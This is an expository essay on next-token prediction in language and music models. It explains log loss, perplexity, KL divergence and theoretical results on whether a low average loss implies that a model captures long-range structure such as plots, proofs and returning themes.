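# Next-token prediction and long-range structure in text and music

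## Next-token prediction, its scores, and what counts as long-range structure

Next-token prediction is the task of giving a probability to every possible next element of a sequence, given the elements so far. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin their training with this task, and many programs that compose music learn from it too. The score is an average over single steps, so a model might score well and still produce a story in which every sentence follows from the last but the events never form a plot. For example, a woman finds a letter, the letter mentions a lighthouse, the lighthouse has a new keeper, and the keeper has a brother. The model might also produce a melody in which every note suits the one before it but no theme ever returns. The question is whether a model that scores well has also captured the plot or the returning theme, or whether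 it could score nearly as well without them.

Very simple models make the gap easy to see. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it, using counts from a body of text. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) print a sentence from a trigram model of Jane Austen's writing that includes "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Neighbouring words fit together, but the sentence as a whole is incoherent. Current models use many thousands of earlier words, and their sentences are coherent. The doubt is now about whether they can keep a chapter, an argument or a musical movement coherent.

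### Tokens and their probabilities

A token is one element of the sequence a model receives. In text, it is a word or part of a word. Wolfram, in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, notes that ChatGPT can make up new words because it uses word parts. A language model has a fixed list of possible tokens, called its vocabulary. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 30,000 to 100,000. Music has no such standard unit. A token may stand for a whole note, one attribute of a note, such as its pitch or length, or another event, such as a change of tempo. The choice affects how much music fits into the context, the earlier tokens a model can use for a prediction. At three tokens per note, a context of 3,000 tokens holds 1,000 notes, a few minutes of piano music at most.

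For each position the model outputs a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a sentence begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and the next word should have a high probability of being "blue", "green" or "clear" and a very low probability of being "refrigerator". $q(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model $q$ assigns to token $x_i$ when the tokens before it are $x_{<i}$.

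Counting can supply these probabilities only for the shortest contexts. Wolfram works from about 40,000 common English words, which make 1.6 billion possible pairs and 60 trillion possible triples, but a crawl of the web contains only a few hundred billion words. There are more possible twenty-word sequences than particles in the universe. Nearly every long context is therefore new, so a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, has to estimate the probabilities.

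### Training on real text, writing from its own

Training adjusts those numbers to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The training program takes a real text, gives the model the first tokens, and reads off the probability the model assigns to the real next token. Then it moves one position along and adds that real token to the model's input, whatever token the model favoured. This procedure is called teacher forcing. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college, give the rule that the model always gets the correct history. Developers usually score a finished model in the same way, on texts kept out of the training data.

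During generation, the program has no correct next token to copy, so it draws one at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Wolfram finds that always taking the most probable token gives flat and repetitive text, and that for essays a setting that sometimes admits less probable words works better, though no theory yet explains why. Taking the most probable token at each step also doesn't guarantee the most probable text overall, a point that the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) discusses. Suppose a story opens with "Once" with probability 0.6 and with "Long" with probability 0.4, and that "Once" has two equally likely continuations while "Long" has only one. Taking the most probable first word gives "Once", but each opening that starts with "Once" has probability 0.3, while the one that starts with "Long"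 has probability 0.4.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that debates about these models often conflate the two procedures, although they can fail in different ways. A model may learn good probabilities and still go wrong when it has to continue from its own mistakes, or it may never learn good probabilities at all. The difference matters a great deal for larger structure. A model scored on chapter nine of a real novel is given eight chapters whose plot a human author kept in order, while a model writing chapter nine of its own novel has to continue from whatever plot it produced in the first eight.

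### Log loss and perplexity

The usual score is log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, define the expected loss of a model $q$ on sequences of $n$ tokens from a source $p$ as

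$$L(q) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[-\log q(x_1) - \log q(x_2 \mid x_1) - \cdots - \log q(x_n \mid x_{<n})\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over sequences from the source. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9, their losses are 1, 2 and 0.15 bits, and the log loss is the average, 1.05 bits. A token with a probability of 0.01 would have a loss of 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot, while better predictions of a token that already had a probability near 1 barely lower it.

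Perplexity expresses the log loss as an effective number of equally likely choices per token. It is 2 to the power of the log loss in bits, or $e$ to the power of the log loss in nats. In the example it is $2^{1.05}$, or about 2.07, so the model's average loss is the same as if it had chosen between slightly more than two equally likely tokens each time.

The bits can also be read literally as the length of a compressed text, since a good predictor can be used to compress data. In lecture slides on language modelling, Lascarides compares codes for one seven-word sentence. Standard character encoding takes 168 bits. A code based on single-word frequencies takes about 77 bits, or 11 per word, and one based on a bigram model, which also considers the previous word, takes about 42, or 6 per word. The extra word of context lowers the perplexity from 2,048 to 64.

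In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and released OpenAI's own figures. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to under 0.8 for the newest models. But perplexity cannot be lower than 1, the score of a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the figures are log-perplexities, or log loss in nats, measured on computer code that OpenAI had held out of training. The corresponding perplexities are about 2.7 and a little over 2.2.

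Scores from different model families may also not be comparable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, lists differences in data and in tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, among the obvious problems with the measure. If another tokenizer cut the three-token text above into two tokens, and the model gave the whole text the same probability, the total would still be 3.15 bits, but the log loss would rise to 1.58 bits per token. A score per character avoids this tokenizer problem.

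And the score covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's reading of the OpenAI chart, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training. A chatbot that keeps an argument coherent for ten pages is therefore weak evidence about next-token prediction alone, because later training may account for some of that ability.

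### How much loss is avoidable

Even a perfect predictor has a log loss above zero, because most texts could have gone on in more than one way. The entropy of a distribution measures its uncertainty:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely notes has 2 bits. For the true distribution of the next token, the entropy is the lowest log loss that any predictor can reach on average. A model with different probabilities does worse by an amount called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

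$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise.

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* gives an example of how earlier context affects prediction. A text mentions early on that the characters went to a bar, and in the next sentence they meet some friends and order something. Drinks are the likely continuation if the context includes "bar", but a three-course menu is just as possible if it includes only the last few words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of such stories take place in a bar and half in a restaurant, and that each order is one token.

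| Order | True probability, bar | True probability, restaurant | Best prediction without the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Cocktail | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Glass of wine | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Three-course menu | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the bar stories, the entropy of the order is 1.5 bits. A model whose context no longer reaches back to the word "bar" has an average loss of 2.5 bits there, so its KL divergence from the true distribution is 1 bit. In the restaurant stories, the entropy is zero and the short-context model's loss is 1 bit, so its KL divergence is also 1 bit.

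That bit is the mutual information between the place and the order. The mutual information between two parts of a sequence, $X$ and $Y$, is the drop in uncertainty about one that comes from knowing the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy of $Y$ once $X$ is known. Here that is 1.75 minus 0.75 bits. The result holds in general, provided the mutual information counts only what the remaining context does not already supply: it is what the best possible predictor loses at a token when an earlier part of the text drops out of reach.

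The excess loss of a model is its log loss minus the lowest possible log loss. Cao and Vempala use an identity that ties it to whole texts. If $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the distributions over complete sequences that belong to the source and the model, then

$$L(q) - L(p) = \frac{1}{n}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q).$$

The excess loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions of complete texts, divided by the number of tokens. Nobody knows $p$ for real books or symphonies, and methods such as Claude Shannon's guessing game with human readers give only rough bounds on its entropy, so we cannot tell how much of a measured log loss of 1.05 bits a better model could remove. Comparing two models does not require knowing the entropy. If one model's log loss is 0.02 bits per token lower than another's on the same source with the same tokens, its KL divergence from the source is also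 0.02 bits per token lower. The improvement may come from better spelling or from a better grasp of the plot, and the difference in loss does not show which.

### Three things called long-range structure

Long-range structure is a relation between distant parts of a sequence, or a property of the whole sequence, that cannot be seen in any short stretch alone. Writers use the phrase in at least three senses.

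The simplest kind of long-range structure is a distant dependency, in which something early in the sequence limits what can come later. The bar limits the order one sentence later, and a character's name in the first chapter fixes the name in the twentieth. In music, if a piece starts in D major, F sharp is more likely than F natural hundreds of notes later. Such a dependency makes particular tokens easier to predict when the early material is in the context, so a researcher can look for it by shortening the context and measuring how the loss changes.

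In a recurring pattern, a whole passage comes back. A ballad has its refrain, and many popular songs have AABA form, in which a phrase repeats, a contrasting phrase follows, and the first phrase returns. When the repeat is exact, a model that can copy from its context will predict most of it with very low loss, but the start of the return is still hard to predict. Composers also bring themes back in altered form. A theme that returns in another key can differ from the original in every pitch token while the distances between its notes stay the same, and a model that only copies tokens would miss this relation.

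Plot consistency and proof validity are properties of a whole text. A forty-line proof is valid only if every line follows from what comes before it, so its validity can't be established from any pair of distant tokens. Validity does affect next-token probabilities, since a source that wrote only valid proofs would give an invalid step a probability of zero. But to predict that zero correctly, a model has to do something equivalent to checking the logic.

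A piece can have one of the three without another. A tune can stay in its key throughout and never bring back a theme, and a song can repeat its refrain accurately while its verses contradict each other about what happened. A model that passes a test for one of the three may therefore fail a test for another.

### Three claims about a good predictor

The word "captured" in the opening question hides a similar ambiguity. When someone argues that a model with a low log loss has learned the structure of stories or music, the argument may involve any of these claims:

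1. The model predicts each token well. Its log loss on real sequences is close to the lowest possible.
2. The model assigns the right probability to whole sequences. A novel with a coherent plot and a novel with equally polished sentences and no plot get the odds that they have in the real world.
3. The model represents the structure that produced the sequences. Something in its internal state stands for the plot, the key or the state of the proof, and its predictions depend on it.

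By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model with perfect next-token probabilities would also give every sequence the right probability. Real models are imperfect, and a small excess loss per token, multiplied by the length of a novel, can become a large divergence between the model's distribution over complete texts and the true one. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* reports that language models are fluent but lose coherence in long outputs, as would be expected if they predicted tokens well but got the probabilities of long sequences wrong. The finding relies on tests from 2024, and models have changed a good deal since.

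Correct sequence probabilities do not strictly imply that a model represents long-range structure either. An imaginary table of the correct probabilities for every possible context would score perfectly without representing a plot. Wolfram's count shows why no such table can exist. A model far smaller than the table has to get its probabilities from some regularity in the data, and this is much of the case for the optimistic view. The dispute is over which regularities the model uses. Pachocki describes most current AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that next-token training mainly fits which tokens occur near each other and misses the fixed rules by which one state leads to the next. Cao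 and Vempala ask whether a small log loss allows any conclusion about latent structure when nobody has specified that structure in advance.

Two inferences therefore need testing, and the rest of the discussion covers both. The first is that a model that predicts single tokens well also assigns the right probabilities to whole sequences. The second is that a model that assigns the right probabilities also represents whatever produced the sequences.

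## The argument that predicting every token predicts the whole

The optimistic case starts from the chain rule, the identity that makes the probability of a whole sequence the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$\bar p(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots p(x_n \mid x_{<n}).$$

The identity needs no assumption about the source, so it holds for novels, proofs and fugues alike. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, puts it at the heart of next-token prediction. It supports a short argument:

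1. The probability of a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities.
2. A model has the right next-token probabilities after every context that the source can produce.
3. The model therefore gives every complete sequence the right probability.
4. A program that draws tokens one at a time from the model produces each complete sequence with exactly that probability, so its output has the same statistics as whole documents from the source.

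The conclusion covers every kind of long-range structure. If 95% of a publisher's detective novels introduce the culprit in the first half, 95% of the model's novels will too, even though training never scored the model on when the culprit appears.

The right probability for the next token depends on everything that could follow it. Cao and Vempala calculate it as the total probability of all complete texts that begin with the context followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all complete texts that begin with the context. Suppose a source produces only finished, valid proofs, and a proof has reached a point where either of two lemmas seems possible. If no valid proof continues with the second lemma, a perfect predictor must give it a probability of zero there, perhaps forty lines before the dead end would become obvious.

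The argument therefore depends entirely on its second premise. Real models are only nearly right, and for some sources no practical computation could make them right.

### Small errors add up

The chain rule also shows what happens to small errors. The probability of a sequence is a product, so the logarithm of the ratio between the source's probability and the model's is a sum over tokens:

$$\log\frac{\bar p(x)}{\bar q(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{q(x_i \mid x_{<i})}.$$

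Averaging both sides over real sequences gives KL divergences:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<i}\sim p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big).$$

The left side is the excess loss per token times the number of tokens, so an excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a passage of 1,000 tokens.

To see what 10 nats means for a reader, we need a measure of how easily anyone could tell the two kinds of passage apart. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The event can be anything that a passage either does or doesn't do, such as contradicting itself. No yes-or-no test of the passage, however clever, can have "yes" rates on the source and on the model that differ by more than this distance. Pinsker's inequality limits it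 in terms of the KL divergence, measured in nats:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\bar p, \bar q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q)}.$$

| Excess loss per token (nats) | Total over 1,000 tokens (nats) | Pinsker's limit on any test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.24 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the limit in the first row rules nothing out. A sharper inequality for large divergences, with the bound $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$, gives 0.99998, which is hardly better. The original inequality keeps the two probabilities within 0.1 of each other on every test of the passage only when the excess is about 0.00002 nats or less. Cao and Vempala prove that the same limit holds on average for a window of 1,000 tokens anywhere in a longer document.

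That is a very demanding standard. For a novel of 100,000 tokens, the permitted excess falls to 0.0000002 nats. Because the entropy of real novels is unknown, nobody could confirm that a model had met this standard.

A large total divergence doesn't prove that a model has lost the structure, though. Suppose a source chooses at every token between two equally likely synonyms, and a model gives them probabilities of 57% and 43%. The excess loss is 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Someone who counted synonyms over that length could nearly always pick out the model's text, but the plot would be unaffected. Now suppose a source's passages always have a consistent plot, and a model gives consistent passages the right relative odds but produces them only once in 22,000 attempts. Its total divergence is also 10 nats, the natural logarithm of 22,000.

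Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, found something like the harmless case when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task and varied the length of the answers. The divergence over whole answers grew in proportion to the length, but the models' coverage did not get worse. Coverage depends on how many of the source's answers the model makes at least $N$ times less probable than the source does. If there are few of these, drawing about $N$ answers from the model and keeping the best will usually yield a good one. Their simplest example is a source that usually produces a 0 and rarely a 1. If the training data contain no 1, the fitted model gives 1 a probability of zero and the divergence is infinite, although the model is right about nearly every case.

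Coverage is too weak to support the argument. One good answer in a hundred attempts is useful when a program can check the answers, but a reader who receives a single novel needs that one to be coherent. In the same experiments, the divergence kept falling throughout training while coverage sometimes deteriorated, so a lower loss did not reliably improve even coverage.

Whether the gap must grow with length also depends on what the model can represent. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure the gap with the Hellinger distance. Like the KL divergence, it limits how well any test can tell the model from the source, but it can't become infinite. If some setting of the model's adjustable numbers reproduces the source exactly, next-token training on enough sequences brings this distance close to zero, and the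 guarantee doesn't weaken for longer sequences. If no setting does, the distance can grow with length. They construct cases in which one available model is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the source, but training selects another whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 n$ for sequences of $n$ tokens, up to a ceiling.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training objective that adds up a loss token by token can avoid an error factor proportional to length. A different statistical method can avoid it but is computationally impractical. Their examples of a source that a model cannot represent exactly include the distribution of all text on the internet, so the guarantee probably does not cover real language models. However, a worst-case theorem does not show that these models actually fail in this way.

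### Right probabilities can be infeasible to compute

A perfect predictor may exist mathematically even if no computer could feasibly compute it. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) point out that the chain rule "says nothing about the complexity of sampling those conditionals".

The standard example is a text such as "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 × 97". A program that can work in any order only has to draw two random primes, 89 and 97, multiply them, and print the sentence. A next-token model has to print 8633 first and then factor it to get 89. Trial and error is enough for four digits, but there is no known practical method for factoring the product of two random primes with hundreds of digits each, and widely used encryption depends on that.

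Cao and Vempala prove this by assuming that no efficient algorithm can factor large numbers of this kind more than 1% of the time. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. It follows that, once the numbers are long enough, the output of any efficient next-token model has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the source. The simple program that starts with the primes matches the source exactly.

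Once the number has appeared in the text, only one pair of factors is correct, so the lowest possible loss on the factors is zero. Any efficient predictor remains uncertain about them and can't reach that loss. Arnon and colleagues, building on work by Vadhan and Zheng, give a general criterion. They compare the true entropy of a source with the entropy its tokens appear to have for efficient predictors that see the real preceding text. An efficient next-token sampler with a small KL divergence exists if and only if the gap between the two entropies is small. The criterion applies even to a model designed with full knowledge of the source, so more data or better training would not close the gap.

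Any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, causes the same difficulty as factoring when its result comes before its input. Arnon and colleagues show that a model that could insert tokens anywhere would avoid this difficulty, since it could write the input first and then put the result in front of it. Enough private memory would also help, because the model could choose the primes before it wrote any output.

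Long arguments partly resemble this example, since a theorem comes before its proof and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The example is weaker evidence about plots and musical themes, because it comes from cryptography and gives no particular reason to think that they are hard in the same way. Still, human authors don't always compose from left to right. A crime writer may choose the murderer before writing the first chapter, and a next-token model has to predict that chapter without knowing the choice.

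Even when every next-token probability is quick to compute, finding the most probable complete sequence can still be hard, as *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains. In a simpler example from *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), computing the exact probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love" requires a sum over exponentially many sequences. Generating many texts and counting those that end in "love" would give an estimate, so neither result refutes the argument. But they mean that a model with perfect next-token probabilities might have no quick way to write a story towards a prescribed ending.

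### How a failed test can lower the loss

Both objections concern a perfect or nearly perfect match with the source. Cao and Vempala set a weaker requirement, that no test of limited size can distinguish $k$ consecutive tokens of the model's text from real ones. They prove that minimising the next-token loss is enough to meet this requirement, at least for one family of neural networks.

They call such a test a distinguisher. It receives the start of a real text followed by $k$ more tokens, either from the same text or from the model, and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 whenever a character who has died speaks again. A test that looked at four or more words would easily distinguish the output of a trigram model, like the one trained on Jane Austen, from real text. Many current benchmarks for factual accuracy or logical coherence also fit the definition.

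The advantage of a distinguisher $d$ is the rate at which it outputs 1 on the model's tokens, minus the rate on the real ones, averaged over real texts $y$ and all positions in them:

$$a(d) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \bar p}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \bar q}\big[d_i(x) \mid x_{<i} = y_{<i}\big] - d_i(y)\Big)\right].$$

If a test outputs 1 for half of the model's windows and a tenth of the real ones, its advantage is 0.4.

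Any test with an advantage is also a recipe for a better model. Write $\alpha$ for the advantage, $s$ for the context and $w$ for a possible window of $k$ tokens. The improved model multiplies the old probability of $w$ by $e^{-\alpha}$ if the test outputs 1, and then divides by a constant $Z(s)$ so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

$$q'(w \mid s) = \frac{q(w \mid s)\,e^{-\alpha d(s,w)}}{Z(s)}.$$

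Suppose that after every context, half of the model's windows and a tenth of real windows fail the test. The factor $e^{-0.4}$ is 0.67, so the share of the model's windows that fail drops from 50% to 40%. The nine tenths of real windows that pass become more probable, and the loss on real text falls by 0.14 nats per window on average.

The windows overlap, so the procedure can't reweight them all at once. Cao and Vempala divide the text into consecutive blocks of $k$ tokens, choose the starting point that gives the test the largest advantage, and reweight only those blocks. They prove that the log loss per token then falls by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. With an advantage of $\alpha = 0.4$ and windows of $k = 20$ tokens, the reduction is at least 0.002 nats per token.

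The reweighting so far requires knowing the test, but the central step of the proof removes that requirement. Suppose training finds the model with the lowest loss among all models of a certain size, but some test still has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against it. Reweighting the model with that test would make it only slightly larger and lower its loss by more than $\varepsilon^2/4k$. So if the best model of the next size up does not improve the loss by that much, no such test can exist.

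This gives a stopping rule, which is to train the best model of one size and the best model of the next, and keep the smaller one if the loss fell by less than $\varepsilon^2/4k$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, the threshold is 0.000125 nats per token. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, and loss can't go below zero, so it can fall by that much at most about 87,000 times. Cao and Vempala choose the first size at random from a range ten times as long as this maximum number of falls, so the first two sizes are enough with a probability of at least 0.9.

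The theorem limits the tests to a size $\ell$ and a running time $\tau$. Every such test on a window of $k$ tokens has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$ against the model that the procedure selects. The model's size is of order $k^2(\ell + k)/\varepsilon^4$, however long the documents are. This improves on Pinsker's inequality, which requires a tiny excess loss that nobody can measure. The theorem depends instead on whether the loss has stopped falling from one model size to the next. A developer could observe this, provided that training finds the best model of each size.

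### How far the theorem reaches

The size of the model is reasonable, but its running time is not. To adjust a single next-token probability, the reweighted model goes through every possible window of $k$ tokens and runs the test on each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 20 there are about $10^{94}$ windows, and every further round of reweighting multiplies the time again. For a vocabulary of fixed size the bound is

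$$\tau\cdot(k2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)},$$

which is exponential in $k$.

The difficulty of factoring suggests that no better proof could avoid this much computation for every source. A small test can check proposed factors by confirming that they are prime and multiplying them, so the theorem applies to it and the selected model has to pass. The model can pass only because the theorem allows it enough time to factor the number. Cao and Vempala suggest that sources with suitable structure may permit shortcuts that avoid the full enumeration. It is unknown whether novels or symphonies have such structure, and the theorem as it stands gives no guarantee for a practical model, which does a modest amount of computation for each token.

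The proof also concerns recurrent neural networks, which read tokens one at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Most current language models are transformers, which can look back directly at every token in their context. The part of the proof about loss minimisation works for any family of models in which the reweighted model is only slightly larger than the original. Cao and Vempala show this for recurrent networks with a construction that keeps two copies of the memory, one to preserve the state at the start of the window and one for scratch space. Extending the proof to transformers would require a similar construction.

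The argument also requires training to find the lowest possible loss for a given model size and running time. In practice, training adjusts a network step by step on a finite sample of text and may end well above that minimum. If two model sizes have nearly equal losses because training failed to find the larger one's minimum, the stopping rule would accept the smaller model without justification. Cao and Vempala leave open how much data the procedure needs.

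The test also receives the text before the window, so despite the window's limit it could compare a returning theme with its first appearance hundreds of tokens earlier, as long as it has enough memory to store the theme. But the model generates only $k$ tokens before the comparison starts again from real text. Cao and Vempala present the independence from document length as an answer to the problem of accumulating errors, but it answers the problem only partly, because a model that writes a whole novel must continue from its own earlier chapters and may drift.

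Averaging over positions matters even more for rare events. Suppose a theme returns once in a piece of 1,000 tokens and the test looks at windows of 20 tokens. Only 20 of the 1,000 windows include the start of the return, so a test for that moment can have an advantage of at most 0.02, even if the model gets it wrong every time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a model could miss every return of every such theme and still satisfy the theorem. Sharan and colleagues similarly showed that a predictor with a short memory can have a low average loss.

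## Why a low average loss can leave out long-range structure

A simple example is a source that produces sequences of 1,000 coin flips. The first 999 flips are fair and independent, and the last always repeats the first, which is the only structure in the sequence. A perfect predictor has a log loss of 1 bit on each of the first 999 flips and 0 on the last, for an average of 0.999 bits per flip. A model that treats every flip as fair and independent averages 1 bit, only 0.001 bits more, and its perplexity is 2 instead of 1.9986. But in half the sequences this model generates, the last flip differs from the first.

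The same failure adds less to the average loss when sequences are longer. With a million flips, the excess loss is a millionth of a bit per token, but the model still breaks the rule in half of its sequences.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) repeats a more general argument by van den Oord and Dambre. Suppose that, for each text, a mixture model has a 1% chance of generating it as an excellent model would and otherwise generates noise. The mixture gives every real text at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its total loss is higher by at most the logarithm of 100, or 6.6 bits, however long the text is. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token, even though 99% of the novels the mixture generates are noise.

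Both can be true because teacher forcing gives the model real text as context. After a few words of real text, the context is very unlikely to have come from noise, so the mixture predicts like the excellent model from then on. During generation, the context is the model's own output, so a sequence that starts as noise continues as noise.

### A short memory is enough for a low average

These sources are artificial, but Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved a result that covers a very broad class of sources. Their predictor uses only the last $L$ tokens. It gives each possible next token its true probability given those $L$ tokens, so no other predictor with the same memory does better. They compare it with an ideal predictor that has the whole past. If the past and the future of the sequence share $I$ bits of mutual information, averaged over positions,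 then

$$\text{average excess loss} \le \frac{I}{L}.$$

With 10 shared bits and a window of 1,000 tokens, the excess loss is at most 0.01 bits per token. The formula doesn't include distance, so the bound is the same whether the 10 bits link neighbouring tokens or tokens a million places apart.

The idea of the proof is that every bad prediction reveals something about the past. Suppose the predictor starts at position $\tau$ with no memory of anything earlier. If it predicts the next token as well as the ideal predictor does, it loses nothing. If it does worse, that token depends on the earlier past in a way the predictor missed. The token therefore carries information about that past, and it now belongs to the predictor's context. The chain rule for mutual information limits how often this can happen:

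$$\sum_{t=\tau}^{\tau+L-1} I(x_{<\tau};\, x_t \mid x_\tau,\dots,x_{t-1}) \le I.$$

Each term is the excess loss at position $t$ of a predictor that uses only the tokens since $\tau$. The real window of $L$ tokens goes back at least that far, so a predictor that uses it has no larger an excess loss. Its total excess loss over $L$ tokens is therefore at most $I$, and its average is at most $I/L$.

The coin flips come very close to this bound. In an endless series of 1,000-flip sequences, the past and the future share at most one bit, the value of the current sequence's first flip. A window of 998 flips is one flip too short to include that value when predicting the last flip. For this window, the bound on excess loss is about 0.001002 bits per token, and the actual excess is 0.001. Sharan and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that the bound is tight for log loss.

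They also prove a matching lower bound for hidden Markov models, sources that move among $n$ hidden states and emit a token from each. The current state carries everything that links past and future, so $I$ is at most $\log n$. For large $n$, some of these sources require any predictor to use a window of at least $c\log n/\varepsilon$ to bring its excess loss below $\varepsilon$, where $c$ is a fixed constant. In their construction, the source steps through its states in a fixed order, and each state favours 0 or 1 only slightly. Many stretches of the order therefore produce similar outputs, and a short window is not enough to tell which stretch the source is in.

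### A melody that loops

Sharan and colleagues illustrate the upper bound with a fixed sequence that repeats forever. A musical equivalent is a melody of 1,024 notes, each either high or low, that restarts whenever it ends. The past reveals only the current position in the melody, which is $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits of information about the future. A listener who knows the melody by heart but joins at a random point will be unsure of roughly the first ten notes, because each note rules out about half of the remaining positions. The listener's total loss is 10 bits, however long the music plays.

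A piece of music might repeat a melody of 1,024 notes in random order. In most such melodies, no run of 20 notes occurs twice before the melody repeats, so a table that lists each run of 20 notes and the note after it predicts each next note with certainty. The table has 1,024 entries, and none of them records that the melody is 1,024 notes long or that it repeats.

The model of the coin flips has a low loss but gives whole sequences the wrong probabilities, as its failure to follow the rule shows. The table of the melody gives whole sequences the right probabilities, and music generated from it returns to the opening on time after a thousand notes, but the table doesn't represent the loop. Both disputed inferences can therefore fail, the one from good token predictions to good sequences and the one from good sequences to a model of whatever produced them.

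Sharan and colleagues see their result as negative for narrative. A short-window predictor can do well on average loss even though it cannot capture long-range structure, so they consider average loss a poor measure for training and evaluating models where such structure matters. They mention *Sunspring*, a science-fiction short film scripted by a recurrent network, in which most sentences make sense but there is no overall plot. They see the result as positive for financial forecasting and for recognising printed text, where users want each step to be accurate.

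They suggest scoring a model only at chosen time steps, so that averaging in easy predictions doesn't hide errors on the hard ones. In the coin-flip example, the loss on the last flip alone is 1 bit for the model that ignores the rule and zero for one that follows it. For text, they compare this to asking a model questions about a passage instead of measuring its loss on every word. A milder option is to give rarer tokens more weight, but they suspect that a version of their proposition would apply to that score too.

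Choosing which steps to measure is difficult. It is easy to see which coin flip matters, but in a novel someone has to find the words that depend on earlier chapters. Later researchers have tried to do this automatically, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that one score built this way correlates with performance on long texts much better than ordinary perplexity does.

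### What a short memory costs to learn

The proposition assumes that the short-window predictor uses the true probabilities, but a real model has to learn them. When Sharan and colleagues replace them with counts from data, the amount of data they need grows exponentially with the length of the window.

The long-range rule may take much less data to learn than counting would require. To learn the coin-flip rule by counting, a model would need a window of 999 flips, which has $2^{999}$ possible contents. A model that can look back at any single flip only has to learn which one matches the last. Twenty sequences are enough in principle, because the chance that any of the other 998 flips agrees with the last one in all twenty is about one in a thousand. So training will not necessarily produce a short-window predictor, even if a good one exists.

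Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, give a prediction method for hidden Markov models with few states and few possible tokens. It averages over the hidden-state sequences that could have produced the data. After $n$ observations, its excess loss is of order $\log n/n$. The best earlier guarantee, for Sharan and colleagues' method of predicting from short windows, was an error of order $1/\log n$. Ignoring constant factors, these are about 0.00001 and 0.07 for a million observations.

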